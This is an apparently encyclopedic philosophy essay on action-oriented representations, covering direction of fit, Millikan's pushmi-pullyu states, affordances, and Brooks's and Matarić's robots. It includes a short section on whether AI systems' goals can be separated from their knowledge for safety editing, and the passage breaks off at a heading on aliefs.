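# Action-Oriented Representation: States That Describe and Direct at Once, in Minds and AI Systems

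## What does it mean for one state to describe and direct at once?

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, an action-oriented representation is an inner state that presents the world in terms of possible actions and is ready to guide them. The idea competes with an older picture, on which a mind has beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be, and reasons from the two to an action. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists from several traditions doubt that most of what goes on in animals, or even in people, works that way. They think many states, here called fused states, represent a condition and steer behaviour in one step, without combining a separate belief and desire. The question has recently spread to artificial intelligence, because finding out what an AI system is aiming at requires asking whether its aims are separate from its knowledge.

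### Two uses of a grocery list

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose the man buys margarine when his list has "butter" on it. The mistake is in the shopping, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective's list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in the list, and the detective deals with the mismatch by changing what is on the paper, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the case.

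Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A descriptive representation, such as the detective's record or a belief, is wrong when it does not match the world. A directive representation, such as the shopping list, an order or a desire, is meant to get the world to match it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief succeeds, by being true, if and only if things are as the believer takes them to be, and a desire succeeds, by being satisfied, if and only if things turn out as the person wants.

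Neither a belief nor a desire is enough on its own to make someone act. Someone who believes the corner shop has butter but doesn't want any stays at home, and so does someone who wants butter but doesn't know where to get it. Practical inference is the reasoning that joins the two, as in "I want butter, the corner shop has butter, so I'll go to the corner shop."

The most widely held theory of desire defines it by how it joins with belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the theory equates desiring something with being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. If the definition left out belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter, since she is disposed to act in a way that brings stuttering about. Including belief also allows the same desire to lead to different actions as beliefs change. A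 shopper who wants butter and learns that the corner shop has closed goes to the supermarket instead.

### The hen's food call

The philosopher Millikan (1995) argued in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that one representation can have both directions of fit. She took the name from the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her simplest case is the call a hen makes to her brood when she finds food.

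Her account rests on the notion of a proper function, which is roughly the effect that explains why a type of thing keeps getting reproduced. A thing can fail to perform its proper function most of the time. Most eyeblinks keep nothing out of the eye, but enough of them have kept something out to preserve the reflex. The function of the food call therefore depends on what it has done for chickens in the past, which is to bring chicks to food and so nourish them.

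That effect makes the call directive. Millikan defines a representation as directive when it has the proper function of guiding its users to bring about the condition it represents. The call's directive content is roughly "come here now and eat".

The call is also descriptive. Chicks that run to a bare patch of ground gain nothing, so the call can do its job in the way that explains its survival only if there is food where the hen is. Its descriptive content is therefore "here's food now". More generally, Millikan defines a representation's truth condition as whatever must hold for its users to succeed by relying on it in the normal way. For example, my belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps me stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

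The directive content comes from an effect, and the descriptive content comes from a condition for that effect. The two contents differ, and either can fail without the other. If a hen calls when she finds grain but the chicks stay under the hedge, the description is true and the direction is unfulfilled. If she calls when she finds only pebbles and the chicks come, the direction is fulfilled although the description is false.

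Finally, Millikan assumes that the call connects directly with the chick's action, so that a change in where the food is produces a matching change in where the chick goes. The chick could in principle infer what to do from a belief that there is food over there and a desire to eat, but on her assumption it makes no such inference.

She makes clear that this is an assumption, as is her claim that selection favoured no other effect of the call on chicks. The second assumption looks doubtful. According to *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare*, very young chicks peck at food and non-food alike, and the hen's calling and pecking help them learn what is good to eat. The review also describes an experiment in which Wauters and Richard-Yris found that chicks went on feeding after the hen's display had finished. If the display persists partly because it teaches, chicks store information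 from it for later use, and a creature that does this is partway to having pure descriptions.

A study of adult hens complicates the picture further. Chris Evans and Linda Evans of Macquarie University played hens recordings of a male's food call, and in half of the tests they first let the hen find a few kernels of corn. Milius reports in *Chicken Speak* that the hens that had eaten corn peered at the ground for less than 3 seconds after the call, while the others searched for 7.5 seconds on average. The corn made no such difference to their response to a call that warns of an intruder on the ground, so it had not simply dulled their responses to everything. The researchers concluded that the food call does more than trigger a searching reflex. These were grown hens listening to males, so the result has little bearing on Millikan's chicks. It also does not establish that the hens form a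 belief and a desire, because a simple mechanism that shuts off searching after a recent find would produce the same result. Danón, in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees*, reads Millikan's own writings as allowing such intermediate cases, and distinguishes "pure" pushmi-pullyu representations from complex ones that allow a more flexible response.

Millikan's example of the honeybee raises the same issue. A returning bee's dance both indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. Yet bees seem to mark the nectar's location on an inner map, and Millikan notes evidence that a bee will ignore a dance that indicates a place where the bee has found a large body of water. She still counts the mark on the map as a pushmi-pullyu representation, provided that the bee only ever uses it to fly there and collect nectar. The classification therefore depends on the mark's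 range of uses, and a mark that also helped the bee find its way home or avoid a rival would have started to work as a plain description.

Some states steer behaviour without representing anything. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen round the body, but it would be odd to call them a command to do so. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome without being tied to one particular behaviour. The state that a hen's call produces in a chick plausibly meets this standard if the chick runs left, right or round a fence to reach her, but would not if the chick could only take one fixed hop. Ward leaves room for directive states that also carry information.

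### Why it is not a description plus an order

Millikan rejects the view that the food call is a combination of two messages, "there is food here" and "come here". Her reason concerns what a creature needs in order to use each kind of message.

A representation that only describes is of no ultimate use to an animal until it combines with a goal, and one that only directs is of no use until it combines with facts. An animal must therefore be capable of practical inference to benefit from either. The chick can benefit from the call without that capacity, so the call cannot be a compound of a pure description and a pure directive.

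The chick cannot detach the description "there is food here" from the call. If it could, it would be able to remember the spot for tomorrow, or keep away because a bigger bird was feeding there. Millikan regards two abilities as advances on fused states: storing information with no immediate use, and holding a goal without yet knowing how to reach it. She expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, since organisms often become more complex by turning one multipurpose structure into several specialised ones.

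The argument supports an order of difficulty, and perhaps of evolution, but it does not imply that a creature loses its fused states once it can reason. Millikan thinks that human intentions are among those that remain. Her definitions may also be too broad, since Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that, combined with her wider theory, they make every representation a pushmi-pullyu one.

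### A robot in a flat

The same contrast appears in machines, where the parts have more exact names. Suppose, for example, that a robot is in the hall of a small flat. The left door leads to the kitchen but sticks one time in ten, leaving the robot in the hall. The right door leads to the bedroom and never sticks.

A **world model** is stored information used to predict what will follow from an action in a given situation. The robot's world model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. From the hall, "go left" leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and "go right" leads to the bedroom with probability 1.

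A **goal** is an outcome that the system selects its actions to bring about. For example, the goal of being in the kitchen can be written as a function U(s′) that equals 1 for the kitchen and 0 for anywhere else. A planning robot scores each action by adding up P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′) over every place it might end up. Going left scores 0.9 and going right scores 0, so it goes left. This calculation is a practical inference in which P plays the role of belief and U plays the role of desire.

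A **policy** is a rule that maps situations, and sometimes goals, to actions. "In the hall, go left" is a one-line policy. The planning robot works out that rule from P and U each time. A simpler robot might store the rule and contain no predictions.

**Reward** is a number that a training procedure gives out to strengthen whatever behaviour led to it, say one point for each arrival in the kitchen. Reward is part of the training set-up and may differ from the trained robot's goal, if it has one, though the two are easily confused. A robot that got all its points in the kitchen may have learned to head for tiled floors, in which case it would stop just as readily in a tiled bathroom.

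Suppose an engineer wants the robot to go to the bedroom instead. In the planning robot, she changes U and leaves P alone. Going left now scores 0, going right scores 1, and the robot turns right. In the simpler robot, she overwrites "left" with "right". This could mean that she has given it a new goal or that she has given it the false belief that the kitchen is on the right. Nothing in the robot settles which, because its one line served as both a fact and an aim, much as the hen's call does.

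### Separate in what sense?

People who ask whether a system keeps its goals apart from its knowledge may have any of three things in mind.

- **Function.** Some states have the job of tracking the world, others have the job of setting targets, and some process combines them.
- **Content.** What the system represents as being so differs from what it represents as to be done.
- **Vehicle.** The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as ink on paper, a pattern of firing neurons or a set of numbers in a neural network. Separation here means that different physical parts hold the goals and the knowledge.

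These can be separated in almost every example so far. The hen's call has one vehicle and two contents, with no division of labour. Anscombe's two lists can have the same wording, and one sheet of paper could even serve as both, but its function changes with the person using it. On Millikan's account, a human intention has one vehicle and one content in two roles. My intention to be in Paris on Friday gets me onto the train, and it also serves as a prediction when I plan the rest of the week. She suggests that a brain which made a second copy for the second role would waste space. The planning robot's P and U have different functions even if they sit side by side on one chip. In a neural network, the same units could carry both, in different patterns.

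Evidence about one kind of separation is therefore weak evidence about another. Goals and facts found in the same patch of brain tissue may still work independently. An animal may also be unable to separate the two contents that a philosopher can state for a signal.

Attributions of belief and desire are not a reliable guide either. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of accounts of what these are. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, and keeps much of its memory in ordinary sentences. On some of those accounts, having beliefs and desires depends only on how a system is disposed to behave and think. Systems with very different internal workings could meet that standard, so the conclusion, even if correct, leaves open whether a language agent's goals and its world model are separate.

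### The two-way test

We need a test that intervenes. Philosophers came close to one in a dispute over "besires", single states that are supposed to be both a belief and a desire. Some theorists use them to explain how a moral judgement can motivate. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that when a person perceives that something is not so, the belief that it is so tends to disappear, while the desire that it be so tends to last.

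Park (2013), in *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, argues for the opposing view. A thirsty person believes that there is water in the refrigerator and is about to open it, but spots a bottle on the table and drinks that instead. The person no longer wants to open the refrigerator but still believes there is water in it. Park adds that the strength of each state depends on different causes: the desire grows with the body's lack of water, and the belief with how clearly the person saw the bottle in the refrigerator.

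Together, the two manoeuvres form a general test of whether a system's goals are separable from its world model, meaning that either can change while the other stays intact. The planning robot passes. Its predictions stayed the same when the engineer replaced U. If she now restores the kitchen goal and tells the robot that the two rooms have swapped places, its predictions change but it still heads for the kitchen, this time through the door on the right. The cheaper robot fails because it has no part she could change that would affect only its goal or only its predictions.

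The second half of the test is easy to misapply, as Park's criticism of Smith shows. Suppose the thirsty person learns that the refrigerator is empty. The desire to open it vanishes together with the belief, so the two look fused. But that desire was derived from the belief and from thirst, and the thirst is still there. The test therefore has to be applied to the end goal, not to the steps towards it. It also has to be applied case by case. Park concludes that besires do not exist, but an example about one adult and a refrigerator can't establish that, since a newly hatched chick might well fail the test that the adult passes. Outside toy examples, we should expect answers of degree, with a change of goal making only some predictions unreliable.

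### What hangs on it for AI

Engineers can build agents that keep describing and directing separate. Belief-desire-intention agents, an established design, have distinct components for what the agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do, so a programmer can edit the desire component directly. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents (2025)*, a survey of attempts to replace such components with learned ones, found that very little of this work deals with desires. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks trained end to end, with no goal component written by a programmer.

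Several ideas for making such systems safe nonetheless assume that the network represents a goal somewhere inside it. Researchers would find the part that represents the goal, check whether the goal is acceptable, and if necessary replace it with a better one while leaving the network's knowledge and skills alone. This is a sensible programme for a network that resembles the planning robot, though the search may be hard. But a network that resembles the cheaper robot has no such part to find. An auditor would find many lines like "in the hall, go left", and any edit meant to change the network's aims could just as well damage what it knows.

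## What are affordances and action-oriented representations?

Millikan arrived at the idea of fused states by asking what signals are for. Other researchers came to a similar idea by asking what an animal or a robot has to perceive to get around.

### Gibson's affordances

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for an action that the surroundings make possible for a particular creature. A stair affords climbing to a person but not to a tortoise. The stair's height is the same for both, so the affordance depends on that height relative to the creature's body.

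In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson argued that we perceive affordances. Drayson's *What is action-oriented perception?* describes the traditional view that Gibson opposed. On that view, perception presents the world without indicating what anyone might do in it, and we represent food as edible or a stair as climbable only in our beliefs.

Gibson also denied that perceiving an affordance requires an inner representation. He thought the light reaching a moving observer has enough structure to guide action without one. An approaching ball shows how that could work. Suppose a ball of width w is at distance D and is coming straight at you at a steady speed v. It takes up an angle of about w/D in your field of view, and the angle grows at a rate of about wv/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the width and gives D/v, the time until the ball arrives.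 A ball that takes up 2 degrees and is growing by 4 degrees per second will arrive in half a second, whether it is a tennis ball close by or a football further away. A catcher who closes a hand when the ratio falls to a certain value doesn't need to estimate the ball's size, distance or speed.

The example is evidence against the idea that catching requires a detailed inner model of the scene. It is weaker evidence that catching requires no representation at all, because something in the catcher still has to track the ratio, and one could say that this represents the time left.

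### Robots that do without a map

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defended a similar view on engineering grounds. He argued that a robot should keep checking the world with its sensors instead of consulting a stored model of it.

One of his examples was a self-driving vehicle that the US Defense Department sponsored in the early 1980s. Its first task was to follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it, but failed because the models were often absurdly wrong. Two teams then succeeded with simpler programs that picked out the part of the camera image that was road and steered to stay on it.

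Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, took the approach further. It wandered around looking for soda cans, picked one up and brought it back to where it had started. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its modules did not send each other messages. For example, after the can-finding module parked the robot in front of a can, the arm module started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would take the can home.

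Herbert found its way back by following rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It followed one set of rules when its fingers were empty and another when they held a can. It had no map, and no part of it represented the aim of collecting cans, though to an observer it seemed to be planning a route. Like the cheaper robot in the flat, it had only rules that served as both fact and aim. An engineer who wanted the cans taken to a different room would have had to write new rules.

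Jiang and Arkin (2015) note that such robots succeed because they work without internal knowledge, but that this also restricts what they can be used for. A user could not have sent Herbert to a particular room, because it had no internal state that could represent one.

Brooks accepted partial models that suited the task of one layer of a robot's control system. He objected to a central model meant to serve every purpose, and to explicit representations of goals. A historical retrospective, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him complaining that critics had read him as rejecting every sort of representation.

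### Clark's middle position

The philosopher Andy Clark took a position between Gibson's and the traditional one in *Being There* (1997). He agreed that animals and people rarely act by consulting a neutral model of the world, but he still thought they had inner representations. These representations are, in a phrase that Drayson quotes, "poised between pure control structures and passive representations of external reality".

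Clark's action-oriented representations describe some aspect of the world and prescribe possible actions at the same time. They differ from pure control structures, such as Herbert's grasp reflex, and from passive representations, such as a street atlas. A reader has to work out a route from an atlas before acting on it, whereas action-oriented representations lead to behaviour without that further thinking.

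Michael Wheeler's version, in *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), is more restrictive than Clark's. In his account, each state is tailored to a particular behaviour and represents the world relative to the creature that has it. If I am about to pick up a cup, a neutral representation might give the cup's position in the kitchen. Wheeler's kind would give it as a forearm's length in front of my right hand, which already partly specifies the reach. A state that fed directly into reaching, looking and ducking would satisfy Clark's description, but it would fit Wheeler's less well.

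Neither description makes clear whether these states include instructions. Mandik (2005), in *Action-Oriented Representation*, requires that a state's content include a command for some behaviour.

### Toto, a robot whose map does the steering

Toto, a robot Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory, is close enough to what Clark describes to show what such a state could be in practice. In *Integration of representation into goal-driven behavior-based robots*, Matarić (1992) set out to give a robot of Brooks's type a map without adding a separate program to read it.

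Toto had a ring of sonar sensors and a compass. Matarić's earlier report, *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990), divides its abilities into three layers:

1. A set of reflex-like rules kept it moving along the edges of walls and furniture without hitting them.
2. A second layer detected landmarks from the robot's own motion. A long run in one compass direction with something steadily close on one side indicated a wall, for example.
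3. A third layer built the map. Each new landmark took over an unused node, which was a small processor of its own, and the node formed links to the nodes for neighbouring landmarks.

A user sent Toto to a landmark by activating that landmark's node. The activation spread from node to neighbouring node, adding up the length of the path as it went. When it reached the node for Toto's current position, that node sent the robot in the direction of the shortest path. When Toto reached the next landmark, the node for that landmark did the same.

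Suppose Toto is in a corridor and someone activates the node for a cupboard. One path goes 5 metres to a wall and then 1 metre to the cupboard. The other goes 2 metres to a doorway and then 6 metres to the cupboard. The corridor node receives a total of 6 metres from the direction of the wall and 8 metres from the direction of the doorway, so it sends the robot towards the wall. If a filing cabinet blocks the last metre of that path, Toto needs the other one. Matarić reports that the robot could detect that it had failed to reach a goal, update the map and find an alternative route.

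Matarić tested Toto in a cluttered office in more than 40 trials over two months. In about a third of them, sensor noise caused Toto to follow the edge of a landmark without recognising the landmark. The map could therefore be incomplete, but the robot did not need precise sensor readings or exact control of its position.

Matarić describes Toto as removing the distinction between the control program and the map. An ordinary navigation program stores its map as data, which other programs can use to count the doors or estimate the cost of a carpet. No other program uses Toto's map in this way. In an example from Conradt (2008), three places form a ring, but the map is made of separately acting nodes, and no node has access to all three places. The map contains every step round the ring, but nothing in the system represents the ring as a whole.

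Toto passes the two-way test because its map and its destination can each change without the other, so it does not have a belief and a desire in one state. Activating the node for the printer instead of the cupboard changes the robot's course but not its map. If the filing cabinet blocks the path, the map changes and the robot still heads for the cupboard. The map can have several active destinations at once, in which case the robot goes to the nearest.

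Toto fuses its knowledge of the office with the procedure for using that knowledge, but keeps its destination separate. Herbert fuses all three. This difference is easy to miss because neither robot has a neutral model that a separate planner consults, and writers on embodied cognition often treat that as the important fact. But a system without such a model can still have goals that one could change independently.

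### Five meanings of "action-oriented"

Philosophers and scientists use the term "action-oriented" for several claims about perception. Drayson distinguishes five:

- **Evolution.** Perception evolved to guide action.
- **Mechanisms.** The mechanisms of perception overlap with those of action, or connect closely with them, as in Herbert.
- **Content.** Perception presents the world in terms of possible actions.
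- **Phenomenal character.** Some perceptions feel like an invitation or a demand to act.
- **Nature.** Nothing could be a perceiver without having some capacity to act.

She argues that none of these implies any of the others without further assumptions. Close connections between sensors and motors worked well in Brooks's robots, but that does not show that human perception evolved to have them, since evolution often produces solutions an engineer would not choose. And if evolution did favour perception that guides action, it may also have favoured perception that supplies material for thought.

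The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg holds that perceiving an object requires knowing what it would be to act in relation to it, which is a claim about the nature of perception. On Drayson's reading, she also argues that our capacity to act is what lets us perceive the properties that objects have independently of us. This is nearly the opposite of claiming that we perceive the world only in terms of what we can do with it, so a philosopher can tie the nature of perception to action without making that further claim.

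### Seeing that one could, and feeling drawn to

The distinction between what a perception represents and how it feels is important for fused states. Drayson takes this distinction from Susanna Siegel's work on affordances (2014). Someone can see that a chair can be sat on without feeling inclined to sit. After a long walk, the same chair may seem inviting. In fewer cases, the experience feels like a mandate to respond, as it may when someone holds out a hand for a handshake.

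The perception that a chair can be sat on is descriptive, even though it describes a possible action. It is true or false depending on the chair and the perceiver's body, and it leaves open whether to sit. Similarly, the edge of a railway platform affords stepping off, and commuters see this without doing it.

Clark's phrase about prescribing possible actions blurs the distinction, and Millikan goes further. In a passage Artiga quotes, she says that when we perceive the layout of our surroundings, we also represent ways of moving through them, and that representing a possibility for action is a directive representation. That seems hasty, because if it were right, the commuters would be ignoring a directive to step off the platform.

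Feeling drawn to act is a better candidate for a fused state, because it presents something about the chair and also pushes towards sitting. But the push might be only part of how the experience feels, not part of what it represents. Philosophers who think the feel of an experience depends entirely on its content would reject that possibility, and others would accept it.

### Drayson's dilemma

Clark and Wheeler claim both that the vehicles of perception are action-oriented, because of their close causal connection with movement, and that the content of those vehicles is action-oriented. Drayson distinguishes these as two of five claims and argues that the usual reasons for either one weaken the case for the other.

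Suppose a climber has two representations of a mountain. One leads the climber to set off up the slope, and the other leads the climber to turn back. The difference in behaviour could be explained by the representations being two vehicles with different effects on action. But then their content doesn't need to include anything about climbing, and they could both simply represent the mountain.

Suppose instead that we perceive the mountain's climbability, as Gibson thought. If we can do this without representing the mountain as being a certain way, we lose the reason to posit representational vehicles, the internal states that carry content. Even someone with another reason to posit them would need a separate argument for classifying them by the actions they guide.

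Drayson says that Clark and Wheeler still need an argument connecting vehicles with contents, though she doesn't claim to have refuted them. Millikan's theory supplies one by deriving directive content from function. On this theory, a vehicle's connection with action gives it directive content if that connection explains why vehicles of its type survived. A defender of action-oriented representation can therefore escape the dilemma by adopting a theory like Millikan's, but must also take on that theory's problems.

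### Is every representation a pushmi-pullyu?

The worst of those problems may be that the theory finds fused states everywhere. Artiga starts from Millikan's general account of representation and argues as follows:

1. Every representation stands between a sender that produces it and a receiver that uses it.
2. The receiver's use of it succeeds in the normal way only under some condition. That condition is the descriptive content.
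3. The representation has the job of making the receiver produce some effect. By Millikan's definition of a directive, that effect is the directive content.
4. Therefore every representation has both kinds of content.

The conclusion that all representations are double follows from what a representation is, so nothing could be a pure description or a pure directive. Yet Millikan believes that humans have both. According to Artiga, Millikan's idea was attractive mainly because it seemed able to explain how pure directives such as desires and orders arose. A theory that makes them impossible can't explain that.

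Some of Millikan's allies would restrict the idea to states tied to a particular response. David Papineau, for example, holds that a state loses its imperative content once it is no longer devoted to any specific behaviour. Artiga replies with the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Suppose some beavers respond to the slap by hiding, others by fleeing, guarding the burrow or attacking the intruder. The slap still means that a predator is near, because those responses were all useful only when one was near. But we can identify that common condition only if there is a definite set of responses that the slap is supposed to produce. So the slap has a set of intended effects, and by step 3 it has directive content.

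This conclusion is fairly weak. An instruction to hide, flee, stand guard or attack rules out little besides carrying on as before. Artiga allows that the directive content of such flexible signals may be much less determinate. Even if every representation has some directive content, a state that nearly settles what an animal does still differs greatly from one that leaves almost everything open.

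Millikan eventually replied that Artiga had misunderstood her position and left out features of it that are incompatible with his conclusion. Step 3 of Artiga's argument does look vulnerable, because Millikan's definition requires a directive to guide its users towards the condition it represents, whereas Artiga's version counts any effect the representation is supposed to have.

The difference matters for beliefs, which can be pure descriptions on the stricter definition. Millikan points out that my belief that the umbrella is in the hall closet may help me work out whether Susan has returned it, as well as helping me stay dry. The belief is useful in both cases, but it doesn't by itself guide me towards any particular outcome. The stricter definition also excludes some of Millikan's own examples of action-oriented representations, such as the perceived paths through a room, because they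 don't guide anyone towards a particular outcome either.

The philosopher Bauer defended the idea of pushmi-pullyu representations in 2020 by separating it from Millikan's theory of content. Bauer argues that these representations help explain how organisms adjust their behaviour to changing conditions without inferring anything, and concludes that if Artiga is right that they do not fit Millikan's theory, the theory is inadequate. But Bauer also thinks Millikan applied the idea too widely, because it suits the simple organisms that make up most of life but explains little or nothing about signalling in complex animals, the perception of affordances, or human thought and language.

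Bauer's reason is that complex creatures, unlike Millikan's chick, may be able to use the description alone. An animal that hides at an alarm call, and an hour later avoids the path where the predator was, has used the description "predator on the path" for a second purpose. Its state was therefore a combination of a description and an instruction. A pushmi-pullyu representation may enter into other kinds of inference, but its description can't be separated from its instruction in this way.

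The idea holds in a narrower form than Clark or Millikan gave it. A state is fused for a particular creature to the extent that the creature can use the state's information only for the behaviour the state is tied to. On this definition, not every representation of a possible action is fused, and a state can be fused whether or not the creature also has a neutral map. We can apply the definition without settling whether every representation has some directive content.

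### Are they representations at all?

Bauer regards fused states as borderline representations at best, because they take so little part in inference. Several philosophers and psychologists would not count them as representations at all.

Part of their case comes from experiments in which perception depends on movement. In the early 1970s, Paul Bach-y-Rita gave blind and blindfolded people a head-mounted camera that drove an array of small stimulators pressed against the back or abdomen. They learned to recognise faces and objects with it. As Mandik recounts, they stopped noticing the tingling on their skin and perceived objects in front of them instead. When someone else increased the zoom on one wearer's camera, the wearer ducked. Only people who had controlled the camera themselves during training experienced objects as being in front of them.

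Later experimenters used a single stimulator on a fingertip, which came on whenever a pen moving across a tablet passed over part of a hidden figure. People who moved the pen themselves could identify the figure, but people who only received the stimulation could not. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë think vision in general works like this. In their view, seeing is a way of exploring the world using practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement, rather than building an inner representation.

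Mandik replies that such cases need representations of an unfamiliar kind. He imagines a creature with one light sensor, which it swings from side to side to locate a light. If it gets a reading of 3 and then a reading of 5, it can't use them unless it can tell which reading came from which side. It could get that information from feeling in its muscles or from a copy of the command it sent to them. If it uses the copy, its perception of where the light is depends partly on a record of its own output. Standard theories explain what a state represents by what normally causes it. Mandik adds that what a creature does can also help determine what the state represents.

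The copied command can also be wrong. If a twig stops the sensor from swinging to the right, the creature will still treat the second reading as coming from the right, and may turn the wrong way. This possibility of error is a good reason to say that the copy represents the sensor's position.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise a more general difficulty. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings cannot be true or false. They doubt that the states of simple creatures are any different, since those states also merely vary with outside conditions. Mann and Pain reply that this overlooks the difference between a natural correlation and a match that something has the function of producing. On Millikan's account, hens' calls exist because their match with outside conditions helped the birds that responded to them, whereas tree rings do not exist for any such reason.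 A call over pebbles is therefore a failure in a sense that an odd tree ring is not.

A critic can accept those functions and still object to the word "representation". Michael Rescorla argued that it is misleading to class such simple states with beliefs and perceptual experiences. Millikan replied that her theory is meant to deny a sharp line between them. *Para uma biosemântica deflacionária* (2026) instead keeps the concept of meaning, as a feature of how living things interact, and gives up the concept of representation.

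The word "representation" is most useful where behaviour depends on something the creature or machine isn't currently sensing. Suppose Toto sets off down a corridor that someone blocked an hour ago. Its current sonar readings don't explain why it went that way, so we have to mention its map, which no longer matches the office. Herbert's fingers close because something has broken a beam, and calling the broken beam a representation of a can adds nothing to the explanation. Chicks that run to a calling hen are closer to Herbert, because they are responding to a sound they can hear. The case for saying that the call represents food therefore rests almost entirely on the call's evolutionary history.

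## Why would a mind that can reason keep using such states?

A chick may have nothing better to guide it than its mother's call. An adult human can store facts, hold goals and reason from the two together, so it is less obvious why any fused states would remain. Millikan thinks that where a fused state would serve a purpose at least as well as a separate belief and desire, our first hypothesis should be that the fused state still serves it.

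The rule is only a guide to where to look first. It doesn't help with a particular case until someone shows that a fused state would do the job just as well. Even then, the mind may no longer use the fused state, because new abilities sometimes take over the work of old ones. Millikan offers intentions, social norms and some uses of language as speculative human examples.

### Intentions

Philosophers commonly assume that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that they will do it. Millikan thinks this link may be a fact about the brain, which may use the same state both to get someone onto the train to Paris on Friday and to plan around the trip. If the mind contained only beliefs and desires, the link would look like part of the meaning of the word "intention".

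An intention directs and describes the same thing. My intention to be in Paris on Friday directs me to be there and describes me as being there that day, so if I miss the train, the direction and the description fail together. With the hen's call, either half can fail alone.

Intentions fit poorly with the narrower definition of a fused state, on which a creature can use the state's information only for the behaviour the state is tied to. If I intend to go to Paris, I can use the information that I will be there to turn down a dinner invitation, ask a neighbour to feed the cat or decide which coat to pack. Millikan's point about saving space depends on this range of uses. Her example is therefore a single state that both describes and directs within a mind that reasons, which makes it quite different from a hen's call.

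Using one state for both jobs also has a drawback, because it would prevent a mind from aiming at something while expecting to fall short. People seem able to do that. A smoker who has failed to quit four times can intend to quit on Monday while doubting that it will work.

### "Believing in" something

Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, asked volunteers at an early session to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". In *Believing In* (2024), she argues that these were things the volunteers believed in, rather than failed attempts at prediction. Believing in something is more like backing a project on a crowdfunding site, which helps make the project happen, than like betting on an outcome that the bet doesn't affect.

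Her main example is a difficult email. If I aim to finish it in three hours, the target helps me decide how long to spend on one sentence and whether to rewrite a weak paragraph. The email would take three hours if nothing went wrong. Something usually does, so I might predict ten hours, but working as if I had ten could lead me to waste time on a single word.

This weakens Millikan's argument from space. Storing the same content twice would be wasteful, but here the target and the prediction have different contents.

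Salamon reports that she had to learn to separate what she aimed for from what she expected. She spent about 20 hours on difficult games, trying to win while knowing that she would probably lose, before she could try fully without expecting to succeed. We would see this if aim and expectation began as one state and separated with practice. But she also says that missing a target used to hurt her pride, and fear of that could have weakened her effort even if the aim and the expectation had always been separate.

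In the online discussion of *believing in*, one reader asked whether the phrase means anything more than "I value". Another replied that "I believe in our ability to execute on our goals" doesn't translate that way. A third suspected that Salamon had split one thing in two, or separated two things that influence each other. A friend who says "I believe in you" may be predicting success. That prediction is a reason to help, and the help makes success more likely.

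Salamon says that believing in a bakery involves both investing in it and predicting that the investment will pay off. On her account, someone could hold that prediction as an ordinary belief and combine it with an ordinary desire for a good bakery. "Believing in" therefore describes a useful kind of commitment, but the commitment may not be a single state.

### Norms, meetings and rudeness

A parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" describes what people at the table do and tells a child what to do. Millikan suggests that the child takes in both as a single thought about what one does. The child doesn't need to form a belief about other people's habits and then a wish to conform.

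Such a state would help people coordinate. The rule of driving on the right keeps me safe only if I follow it and can expect others to follow it too. If the same state produces both my driving and my expectation, the two can't diverge. Millikan adds that a mechanism that spreads useful norms would probably spread some pointless ones too, and the rule about peas may be one of them.

Other norms apply only to people in a certain role. When a university catalogue says that professors will hold office hours every day during registration week, it gives professors an intention and students an expectation. A student can use that expectation to find a professor or avoid one, so for the student it works as an ordinary belief.

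People can also separate the two halves of a norm. A queue-jumper relies on an accurate expectation that everyone else will queue, but has no inclination to queue. Millikan accepts that modern adults can do this, and limits her claim to the unreflective parts of life. Unless she can say in advance when someone is being unreflective, the claim is hard to test, because any counterexample could be attributed to reflection.

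Some sentences, which philosophers call performatives, help to bring about what they describe. Suppose the chair says "The meeting is adjourned", but the members go on to debate three more motions. In one sense the meeting is over, but in another the chair's words have not come true. Millikan explains this by giving the sentence two truth conditions. The right person must say it at the right time, and the proceedings must then come to a close. Only the first condition is met here. The sentence also directs the members to bring the proceedings to a close.

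Her last example is what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "rude" or "graceful", which seem to describe something and recommend an attitude to it. She proposes that "rude" describes behaviour as the kind that tends to cause a certain reaction in the speaker's and hearer's community. The word's function is to produce that reaction in the hearer, and it keeps this function because hearers who meet the person described usually find that they would have reacted the same way unprompted. She is hesitant about this case because an attitude is not quite a directive. Speakers can also use the description without recommending the usual attitude, as when someone calls a comedian rude and means it as praise.

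These examples from language are weak evidence about what happens in a hearer's mind. The chair's sentence can both describe and direct even if each member responds to it by practical inference, reasoning "the meeting is over, I want lunch, so I'll go." Millikan argues from thought to language, saying that if minds contain such states, we should expect language to have ways of passing them on, so she can't also use the language as independent evidence for the states.

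### Aliefs

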